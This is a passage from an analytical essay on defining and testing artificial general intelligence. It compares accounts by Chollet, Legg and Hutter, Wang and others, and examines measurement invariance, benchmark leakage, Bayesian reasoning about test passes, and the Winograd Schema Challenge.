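The average covers a chosen scope, a set of tasks that each have a value attached. The skill level is the threshold for solving the task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program also works on the test. The expected value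 covers the possible courses of training, and courses that don't lead to sufficient skill add nothing to it.

Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same level. For both, the generalization difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1, but the first needs experience of 0.2 and the second needs 0.5. The first system's ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second's is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so on this game the first is twice as intelligent.

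Chollet regards generality as a matter of degree within a scope, and thinks a single scale for all possible minds is a mistake. Even human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore proposes human tasks as the scope for general AI, along with a starting point close to the knowledge people are born with. The ARC benchmarks grew out of this proposal.

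On this account, the quick learner is highly intelligent and the bundle is not, since the bundle's developers supplied the solutions. The forgetful expert gets no credit for its existing knowledge, which counts as priors. Its forgetting may not lower its score, because Chollet's basic formula has the system start afresh on every new task. Its score depends on how fast it learns within a session. The uneven mathematician's score depends on how much training each of its skills took, which can't be determined from its results alone.

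*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Legg and Hutter raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do far more. Existing skill sometimes matters more than learning speed, for example when a patient needs a surgeon.

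### The abilities of an educated adult

A system can also be general by having the full range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard and takes its list of these from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed. Extra strength in one ability does not make up for a gap in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) defends this by arguing that a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually has trouble functioning.

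The forgetful expert fails because it cannot store long-term memories. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), models from 2024 and 2025 also fell short of the standard partly because of poor long-term memory storage. The quick learner fails because it lacks an educated adult's knowledge. The uneven mathematician is harder to judge because office work isn't an ability in the theory. It fails if a weak memory causes its mistakes, but it may pass if they come from a kind of carelessness that the theory leaves out.

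A bundle of specialized programs might pass a test of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter warned that a computer could combine separate programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on, and get a respectable IQ score while being nearly useless at anything else. Psychologists can ignore this possibility because no human is built that way.

### The ability to do most paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test" in 2005, which Wang quotes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. It measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The charter is stricter because acceptable performance is not enough to meet its definition.

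The share of paid work a system can do depends on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. It can also change while the system stays the same. If machines make translation almost free, translation will be a smaller part of the economy, and a system that is good at little else will be able to do a smaller share of paid work. Morris and colleagues add that some tasks need intelligence but have no clear price. They also distinguish being able to do a job from being employed to do it, since employment may depend on the law.

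The bundle is general if its programs can together do whole jobs, since an employer need not care whether one program or several do the work. The quick learner isn't general yet but might be after a few weeks of training. The forgetful expert fails at any job with continuing clients or projects, unless written notes can replace its memory. The uneven mathematician fails too, because office work is a large part of the economy and very few people earn a living by proving theorems.

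### Adaptation with limited resources

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and time, must be open to unforeseen tasks, and must respond in real time. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that it adapts by summarising its past experience, using the summary to predict what will happen, and dividing its resources among the demands on it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) builds on this to define one system as more general than another if it can adapt to a wider class of environments within realistic limits.

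Under Bennett's stricter rule, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and others too. Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan and carry out useful experiments. The rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked. For example, a system that can do a million tasks is not more adaptable than one that can do ten if it cannot do one of those ten. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that people may be able to compare the intelligence of some systems without being able to assign a number to all of them.

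Bennett also objects to crediting software alone with intelligence, because a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, including the people who decide what success is. By the same reasoning, each of Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 belongs to a different combination of model and harness, not to the model alone.

On this account, the quick learner is general, but the bundle is not, however many tasks it covers, because it cannot adapt. The forgetful expert can adapt only within a session. The uneven mathematician falls short of Bennett's standard if it can't do office work that human scientists can do. Under Wang's definition, whether it improves with practice matters more. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people judge animals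 and human experts.

### The verdicts side by side

| Account | Bundle | Quick learner | Forgetful expert | Uneven mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of competence | General if it covers enough tasks; Morris and colleagues also require learning | Not yet general | General if most tasks fit into a session | Depends on the share of office tasks |
| Goals across environments | Low score | High score | Loses reward where old events matter | Score barely affected |
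| Learning efficiency | Low score | High score | Depends on learning within a session | Depends on the training needed |
| Educated adult's abilities | Could pass with a program for each ability | Not general | Not general | Depends on the cause of its mistakes |
| Most paid work | General if it can do whole jobs | Not yet general | Not general, unless notes are enough | Not general |
| Adaptation | Not general | General | Adapts only within a session | Not general for Bennett; for Wang, depends on improvement |

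None of the four systems gets the same verdict under every account. The verdicts differ most for the bundle and the quick learner. The bundle tends to do better under accounts based on present competence, while the quick learner does better under accounts based on learning. A system that had wide competence, learned fast and remembered what it learned would do well under nearly all six accounts, so the choice of account matters most for systems that lack one of these strengths.

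### Generality as a cause and as a total

These accounts also differ over whether measures of generality are reflective or formative. On a reflective view, generality is something in the system, such as a powerful learning method, that helps it play chess, translate letters and plan journeys. On a formative view, a system is general simply because it does all these tasks well.

Correlated scores need not have a single cause, as in the mutualism model of intelligence. Chollet gives the example of physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, but fitness comes from many connected factors, such as lung capacity and muscle. Some psychologists equate *g* with general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without referring to the psychological research.

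Breadth of competence and ability to do paid work are formative, since each is a total over tasks. Universal intelligence is also formative, because Legg and Hutter describe it as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning. Wang's account is closer to the reflective view, because he looks for principles that produce intelligent behaviour. Chollet's account has elements of both, since his formula averages over tasks but he treats skills as products of one learning process. The educated-adult account also has elements of both, since its underlying theory puts *g* above the separate abilities, while the AGI Score adds the abilities up.

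If generality is a cause, a test can track it in Borsboom's sense, as a thermometer tracks temperature. The test can use just a few tasks, and they need not resemble anything people do at work, as long as the results depend on generality and little else.

If generality is a total, testing for it is more like running an opinion poll. The tasks have to represent the whole set, so a few odd puzzles aren't enough. If a system succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a list, its success rate on the full list is probably between about 72% and 88%. But this calculation needs a list to draw from, and Morris and colleagues think it impossible to list everything a general system could do. They suggest a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding new tasks.

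### Replacing intelligence with generality

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. Their first reason is that no field has a stable definition of intelligence. They also compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks with their ratings on LMArena, which are based on the answers people prefer, and with their results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not reliably do better elsewhere.

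Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests. "Generality" is the aim of building a system that does many tasks well. "Stability" is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and "realism" is the belief that a real inner property explains success. They keep only the first assumption, which in effect makes generality formative. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a distribution of tasks, which sets how likely each task is to come up.

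To show that the first assumption can stand alone, they imagine engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The "generality engineer" trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. The "stability engineer" decides in advance that handball and badminton are the important ones, and the robot fails at polo. The "realism engineer" looks for a single athletic ability behind all three sports and cannot find one that fits their conflicting demands.

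The example is less convincing than it looks. The first robot can play polo because its engineer included polo in the distribution, and the example gives no reason to think it could play tennis. Choosing a distribution is much like choosing a fixed set of tasks, and people who disagree about intelligence will also disagree about the distribution. Dhar and colleagues offer a theorem on how learning several tasks improves predictions about new ones, but it applies only to new tasks from the same distribution. Predicting success outside that distribution requires some other reason, such as a common cause.

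Dhar and colleagues concede that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks. They therefore add a second measure, based on work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, for which they sort tasks by difficulty. With h for difficulty, ψ(h) for the success rate at that difficulty and h̄ for the average difficulty of the tasks on which the model succeeds, the spread S and the generality Γ are

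S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh and Γ = 1/S.

They intend a high Γ to identify models that succeed consistently up to some difficulty and then fail. But the formula gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that does every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and about 0.11 to one that does every task up to difficulty 10. The second model gets the lower score even though it can do everything the first can and much more. A better formula might avoid this result, but the word "generality" clearly needs as much explanation as "intelligence" does.

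### A vague concept or several concepts

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued in June 2026 that AGI is a vague concept, and that disputes about borderline cases grow as systems approach it. "Tall" is vague in the same way, because nobody can name the exact height at which a person becomes tall, though everyone agrees about people far above or below it.

A simple model shows why disputes would grow. Suppose generality runs from 0 to 100, and a hundred people have cutoffs for AGI spread evenly between 60 and 90. When the best system is at 40, they all say that AGI does not exist. At 75, half say that it does, although nobody has changed their mind about what the word means. At 95, they all say that it does. On this view, the quarrel over Astra need not mean anyone is confused, and a contract can deal with the problem by choosing a number, just as many countries set the legal age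 of adulthood at 18.

The model assumes that everyone uses the same scale. Morris and colleagues come close to assuming this when they place rival definitions at different levels of their framework. They put the view that language models are already AGIs at Emerging AGI, OpenAI's charter at Exceptional AGI, and several others, including one by the roboticist Murray Shanahan, at Competent AGI. But Shanahan's definition concerns the ability to *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can, so the quick learner would satisfy it while still unable to do most tasks at a Competent level.

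Others think "AGI" names no single property. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions ranging from flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Wang argues something similar about AI as a whole. Researchers have tried to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, separate mental functions, and the general principles of thought. Wang regards these as different research fields that share a name for historical reasons, so progress in one need not be progress in another.

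If the term "AGI" is only vague, disputes about which systems qualify should fade once systems pass the highest cutoff anyone uses, but if it covers several properties, the disputes will continue for as long as systems are strong in some and weak in others. For example, even people who agreed on exact cutoffs for breadth and for learning would still disagree about a system that could do nearly every existing job but could not learn a new one.

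## Whether passing a fixed set of tests shows generality

Whichever property a definition of AGI targets, a battery of tests is useful only if passing it is good evidence of that property. The usual reason for thinking so comes from the testing of people. In full, the argument runs:

1. In people, passing the battery goes with broad ability.
2. The same link holds for AI systems.
3. Nobody prepared the system for these particular tests.
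4. The tests represent the whole range of tasks that the claim of generality covers.
5. So a system that passes the battery is general.

The conclusion is only probable, since even among people a good test result is sometimes misleading. Critics of AGI tests mostly accept the premise about people and dispute one of the other three premises.

### Why a short test works for people

Psychologists fit their tests to a particular population. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for a personality test. Researchers choose the traits they want to measure, write questions that should reflect those traits, and give the questions to a sample of people, such as English-speaking adults. They then use factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates how closely each answer goes with each trait, and drop the questions that work badly. The finished test suits people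 like those in the sample but may not suit others, just as the SAT, an American exam for older teenagers, would not suit small children.

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because the examiner can assume the abilities that practically every candidate has. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly also read a bus timetable, remember what a client said yesterday and count the cups on a table, so the exam doesn't test these abilities. An AI system may pass the same exam but lack one of them.

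### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the construct in the same way in two populations, such as people and AI models. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every answer, every level y and every group g.

Here X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the construct, and F for the distribution of answers. In words, if two test takers have the same level of the construct, knowing which is a person and which is a model doesn't help you predict their answers any better.

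Researchers often check this with a simple model of each question i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i,

where α_i is the expected score of someone whose ξ is zero, λ_i is how much the score rises with each unit of ξ, and ε_i is noise. Suppose that people score 20 + 6ξ on an exam, so that a score of 80 means an ability of 10. Language models have read far more textbooks, and perhaps they score 50 + 6ξ. A model that scores 80 then has an ability of only 5. The exam still ranks the models correctly against one another, but it misleads anyone who compares them with people. If λ differs as well, even the gaps between scores change their meaning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats direct comparisons of human and model scores as uninterpretable until researchers have shown that both α and λ match.

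Passing a fixed set of tests often doesn't seem to show generality. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people and 18 models on simple questions. People were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%). The models got 83% of the picture questions right and 98% of the mathematical and algorithmic ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the human and model figures come from overlapping but different sets of questions. If a single ability lay behind all the categories, the reversal would mean that α differs between people and models, but λ might or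 might not differ too.

Models resemble human test takers more closely on ordinary exams. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that questions can rank in much the same order of difficulty for models as for people, though this varies widely between subjects and tests. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in trial runs of new exams. Some test batteries may therefore measure the same abilities in AI as in people while others may not, so the makers of each battery have to check.

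Average scores similar to people's are weak evidence of generality. A model that answered "4" to every question on a five-point personality test would average 3 if half the questions had reversed wording, because the tester would convert those answers to 2. Human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model would look like a balanced person even though it had ignored the questions. Sühr and colleagues report that some chat models respond in much this way.

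### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed and stored every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse for an hour as well as an intelligent person does, but only by looking up its replies.

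Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the list would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, counts against its intelligence. Legg and Hutter would call a big enough lookup table intelligent.

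The objection that a lookup table would be too large doesn't apply to a fixed set of tests. A table of answers to a 500-question exam fits on a few sheets of paper. We can tell that the table isn't general without a theory of mind, because it would fail on any question that wasn't on the exam.

Real models can reach the same answers as people by a different process, even though they are not lookup tables. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. Someone who had seen only the easy cases would have wrongly expected the models to withhold judgement in the doubtful ones. A different process need not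 be worse, but it makes predictions based on human experience less reliable.

### Leaked questions and training for the test

Programs could pass intelligence tests long before language models existed, because their developers had already solved the puzzles. *On the Measure of Intelligence* describes developers working out how a type of puzzle works and writing the solution into a program, much as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY.

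A language model can learn a test's answers from leaked questions, without anyone writing the solution by hand. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the 445 benchmarks in their review reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely. Training on close imitations of the test breaks no obvious rule and is harder for outsiders to detect than a leak.

Branford and Kraft describe two cases that damaged trust in published scores. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single system earned all the scores, which matters a great deal for a claim that one system can do everything. In the other case, in late 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics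 problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which neither organisation disclosed until the model's release, and had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained on them, though none of this shows that it did.

A model's mistakes can also show that it was prepared for the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the material. A model that answers correctly without the information it needs has probably learned something about the test rather than the patient. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of the wrong answers came from models that solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and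 overlooked the detail the researchers had changed.

Students prepare for exams too, and a law student who works through old papers learns some law. A higher score is evidence of generality only to the extent that the improvement carries over to other tasks. Test makers can partly check this by keeping some questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 private, so if later models do much better on the public ones, those prompts probably leaked into their training data. Private questions protect less against training on similar tasks, because such training raises scores on both sets.

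### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far preparation can weaken the evidence. If G means that a system is general, then

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) P(G) ÷ [P(pass | G) P(G) + P(pass | not G) P(not G)].

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 100 are general, so the prior probability of generality is 10%. If 90% of the general systems and 5% of the other 900 pass the battery, 90 general systems and 45 others pass. The probability that a passing system is general is therefore 90 ÷ 135, or about 67%.

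Now suppose that the battery becomes well known and developers train for it, while the questions and pass mark stay the same. General systems still pass 90% of the time, but the false-pass rate rises to 60%, so 540 systems that are not general also pass. The probability that a passing system is general falls to 90 ÷ 630, or 14%, only slightly higher than the 10% before the test.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the false-pass rate of a real AGI battery. Researchers could estimate it by taking the systems that pass and testing them on related tasks that nobody has trained them for. Someone who initially gives a system a 50% chance of being general, instead of 10%, reaches 95% after a pass on the original battery and 60% after a pass on the compromised one. Two people can therefore agree about the test and its result but disagree about whether the system is general. A failure on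 the compromised battery is still informative. With the 10% prior, 10 general systems and 360 others fail it, so a system that fails has less than a 3% chance of being general.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

Even a perfectly secret battery of tests contains only some of the tasks that a general system should be able to do. Projectibility is the degree to which success on observed tasks supports predictions about unobserved ones. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" to show why such predictions are hard to justify. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit both descriptions equally well. But the two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined from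 that date on.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to AI. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant texts attached. The model may be good at legal reasoning, or it may be able to answer legal questions only when somebody else has found the texts. A thousand more questions of the same kind would not show which is true, but one task that requires a search for current law might.

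Testing more subjects doesn't necessarily give better evidence of generality either. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding may be general, or it may only be good at short tasks with fixed inputs and a familiar format. We would expect it to pass a medical exam in the same format in both cases, so adding that exam wouldn't help us tell which is true. Reynolds recommends varying the conditions that might matter, or sampling directly from the tasks that people care about.

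Few benchmarks do the latter. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 conference articles to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with a language model, and had experts select and read the final 445. Fewer than 10% of these benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17% drew even some of their questions at random from a defined set, which is necessary to generalise from a sample as a pollster does. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

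### Why separate results may not combine

Joining several studies into a chain doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain, and gives an example from legal research. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These results don't show that the lawyers' final memos will be sound. If the tool misses a decisive precedent in 20% of cases, a fifth of the memos could be wrong even though both results are accurate, because the first study didn't test the search and the second counted only invented citations.

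Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools search reliable databases. But Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

A chain can fail even if both studies cover the same systems and tasks. Suppose system A scores high on a benchmark and makes 10 errors in 100 drafts, while system B scores low and makes 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 errors, or 90%. Anyone who applies that rate to both systems will expect one error to remain in A's drafts and four in B's. But reviewers may catch only half of A's errors, because they are subtle omissions, and all of B's, because they are obvious inventions. Five errors then remain in A's drafts and none in B's, so A's final work is worse despite its higher benchmark score.

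Passing separate tests of reading scanned documents, writing code and answering legal questions in an AGI battery does not show that a system could combine those skills, for example to read a scanned contract, find where the billing software departs from it, and advise the client. The passes are also weaker evidence of generality if the tests share questions or sources, because one leak of test material could then explain several of them.

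### Easy questions and consistency

A claim of generality covers how reliably a system does each task as well as which tasks it can do. Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure this reliability. Its 544 prompts are in groups of four, and the prompts in each of the 136 groups require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each model.

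The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Some drop is inevitable, since small error rates add up. If Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a chance of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of getting all 16 tries right. The actual figure is 92%, which means its errors cluster on particular prompts. Yet a model that fails one prompt usually solves the other three in the group. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts. A battery with only one version of each task could easily miss such a gap,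 or make it look like a complete lack of the skill.

The researchers chose prompts that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed, so the 86% doesn't measure the models' reliability on easy tasks in general. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because the researchers didn't ask any one person for 16 answers in a row. Four people each tried the original prompt of every group once. About 91% of their answers were right, but all four succeeded on only 86 of the 136 prompts. The exam shows that a single-try score can miss failures that would matter to an employer who needs the right answer every time.

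### One system that passes unrelated tests

Defenders of fixed test batteries can reply that the critics' alternative explanations are far-fetched when one system passes many unrelated tests. Separate tricks might explain success in chess and translation. But if the same system also writes software and diagnoses illnesses, a general ability explains all four successes, while the alternative needs a different trick for each.

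Bayes' rule shows how strong this reply is. Suppose a narrow system has a 20% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, and a general system has a 90% chance. If the results are independent, the narrow system passes all four with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the general system with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Passing all four then raises the probability that a system is general from a prior of 10% to about 98%.

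The reply mainly supports the premise that the link between tests and broad ability holds for AI. It also lends some support to the premise about range, since an ability that helps with four unrelated tasks will probably help with a fifth. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together across models, as we would expect if the reply were right. But the reply depends on nobody having prepared the system for the tests. If developers trained a narrow system for all four, it might have an 88% chance of passing each, and four passes would raise the probability that a system is general only from 10% to 11%.

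Requiring a single system to take every test does not ensure that passing them shows generality. The rule excludes a bundle of specialist programs behind a dispatcher, but developers can still train one neural network on several specific tasks. Passing is much stronger evidence of generality when the tests are new and unlike anything in the system's training.

### The *Nature* comment

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, does not rely on a fixed set of tests. They write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous). People attribute general intelligence to one another because of what they say and do, without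 inspecting anyone's brain, and the researchers ask readers to judge machines the same way.

Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes the comment's three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation of the kind Turing had in mind. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. The next level includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues placed the best models at the first two levels, and AI has since produced results that belong near the third. Kelly and colleagues cite a reported formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Lean 4 is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

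Chen and colleagues reject several requirements for general intelligence that some people would fail too. They argue that an occasional invented fact should not disqualify a machine, because humans also have false memories. Limited means of communication should not disqualify it either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also reject a requirement to learn quickly, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

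This argument supports the premise that the link between performance and ability holds for AI. Anyone who accepts a conversation as evidence about a stranger but not about a machine needs a reason for the difference. Maudlin's reason is that when a person answers well, the listener also knows that a human brain produced the answers, and that knowledge is part of the evidence. He is right that background knowledge matters. A bar exam, for example, can leave out counting cups because we already know that the people taking it can count. But this only justifies asking for more evidence from a machine, and Chen and colleagues point to more evidence than anyone asks of a person.

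Their case is weaker on the range of tasks. The comment starts by defining the system in question as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that it dismisses the demand for bodily tasks as anthropocentric, although its own definition takes humans as the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system might have general intelligence in some ordinary sense and still lack abilities that many people include in AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, which identifies a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. Readers who reject that theory will want evidence about how the models work.

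Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, which success on well-known tests does not establish. Some of their evidence is now outdated. They treat AI's mathematical results as isolated successes on problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but the generalized Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. Their objection to familiar tests doesn't depend on those examples, though. It concerns preparation and range, and the defenders' appeal to equal treatment does little to answer it.

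### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AGI claims also accuse their critics of changing the standard once AI meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that chess lost much of its status as a proxy for thinking after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that GPT-4.5 received little news coverage when it passed the Turing test in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" after each such success to keep humans special.

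The charge is serious because if a sceptic rejects every test as soon as a machine passes it, no evidence could count against the sceptic's view. *The AGI Mirage* credits the sceptics with several successful predictions, but identifies the same danger in dismissing each new capability as "not real intelligence".

*Summits and Goalposts* calls the charge "too quick" and compares these abilities to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. Before computers, for example, every strong chess player was a person who could do many other things, so it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine that played well. But Deep Blue could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that the two do not go together in machines as they do in people.

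The Bayes example gives another good reason to change one's mind. Someone who said in 2020 that passing a certain battery would be strong evidence of AGI can call it weak evidence in 2026 without contradiction if the false-pass rate has risen from 5% to 60%. But the defenders' suspicion is fair unless that person can point to something that suggests such a rise, such as leaked questions or a closely related task at which the system fails.

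The charge of moving the goalposts mainly concerns the premise that the tests cover the whole range. If critics agreed that a battery covered everything they meant by "general", they cannot fairly enlarge the range just because a system has passed. Still, their agreement doesn't prove that the battery was broad enough, since everyone may have overlooked the same tasks. People who say a system is general can also face the charge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI until existing systems meet it. Both sides would find it harder to change their criteria if they wrote down beforehand which results would count as success and which later discoveries would overturn it.

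## Forecasting questions that resolved early, strangely or not at all

Forecasters have been writing down criteria for general AI since before today's models existed. A milestone question asks when or whether AI will meet stated criteria, and its resolution is the final ruling, which can be yes, no, a date or ambiguous. The best-known example is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which a user called Anthony posted in January 2020 on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. The question can stay open until 2200.

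Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. A system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students in SAT mathematics, using only images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
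- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be a single unified system rather than a bundle of specialist programs. For example, it must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects shown in the game. According to the question, a typical college-educated person can easily meet all four criteria.

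### Pronouns and common sense

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. In his standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. "It" means the trophy, but would mean the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of objects and containers to tell which one is meant. A program that guesses gets about half the questions right, while people get about 95%.

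*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly AI passed the test. The best entry in a 2016 competition scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard collection, and in November another reached 90.1%. A system had therefore met the 90% mark on the original sentences two months before the Metaculus question opened.

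The successful models had learned from huge amounts of text, and some had extra training on similar pronoun problems. A model could answer 37 of the 273 sentences correctly by picking the noun that more often appears with the key word. If a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. When other researchers corrected for such clues and for lenient scoring, the models' results fell considerably.

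Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's creators, conclude that the challenge was easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve these problems because people seem to use it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

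The Metaculus question specifies a "robust" version of the test and suggests Winogrande, a collection of about 44,000 sentences. Its makers filtered out sentences with obvious statistical clues, but Kocijan and colleagues find that its sentences are often flawed and fall far short of meeting Levesque's rules. They also report that models later reached near-human scores on all the collections.

Their judgement in 2022 that AI still lacked common sense is partly out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models of 2026 answered at least 96% of simple questions correctly on a single try. The Winograd criterion is still a poor measure of generality, because the models that met it in 2019 could do little of what later models can do.

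### SAT papers in the training data

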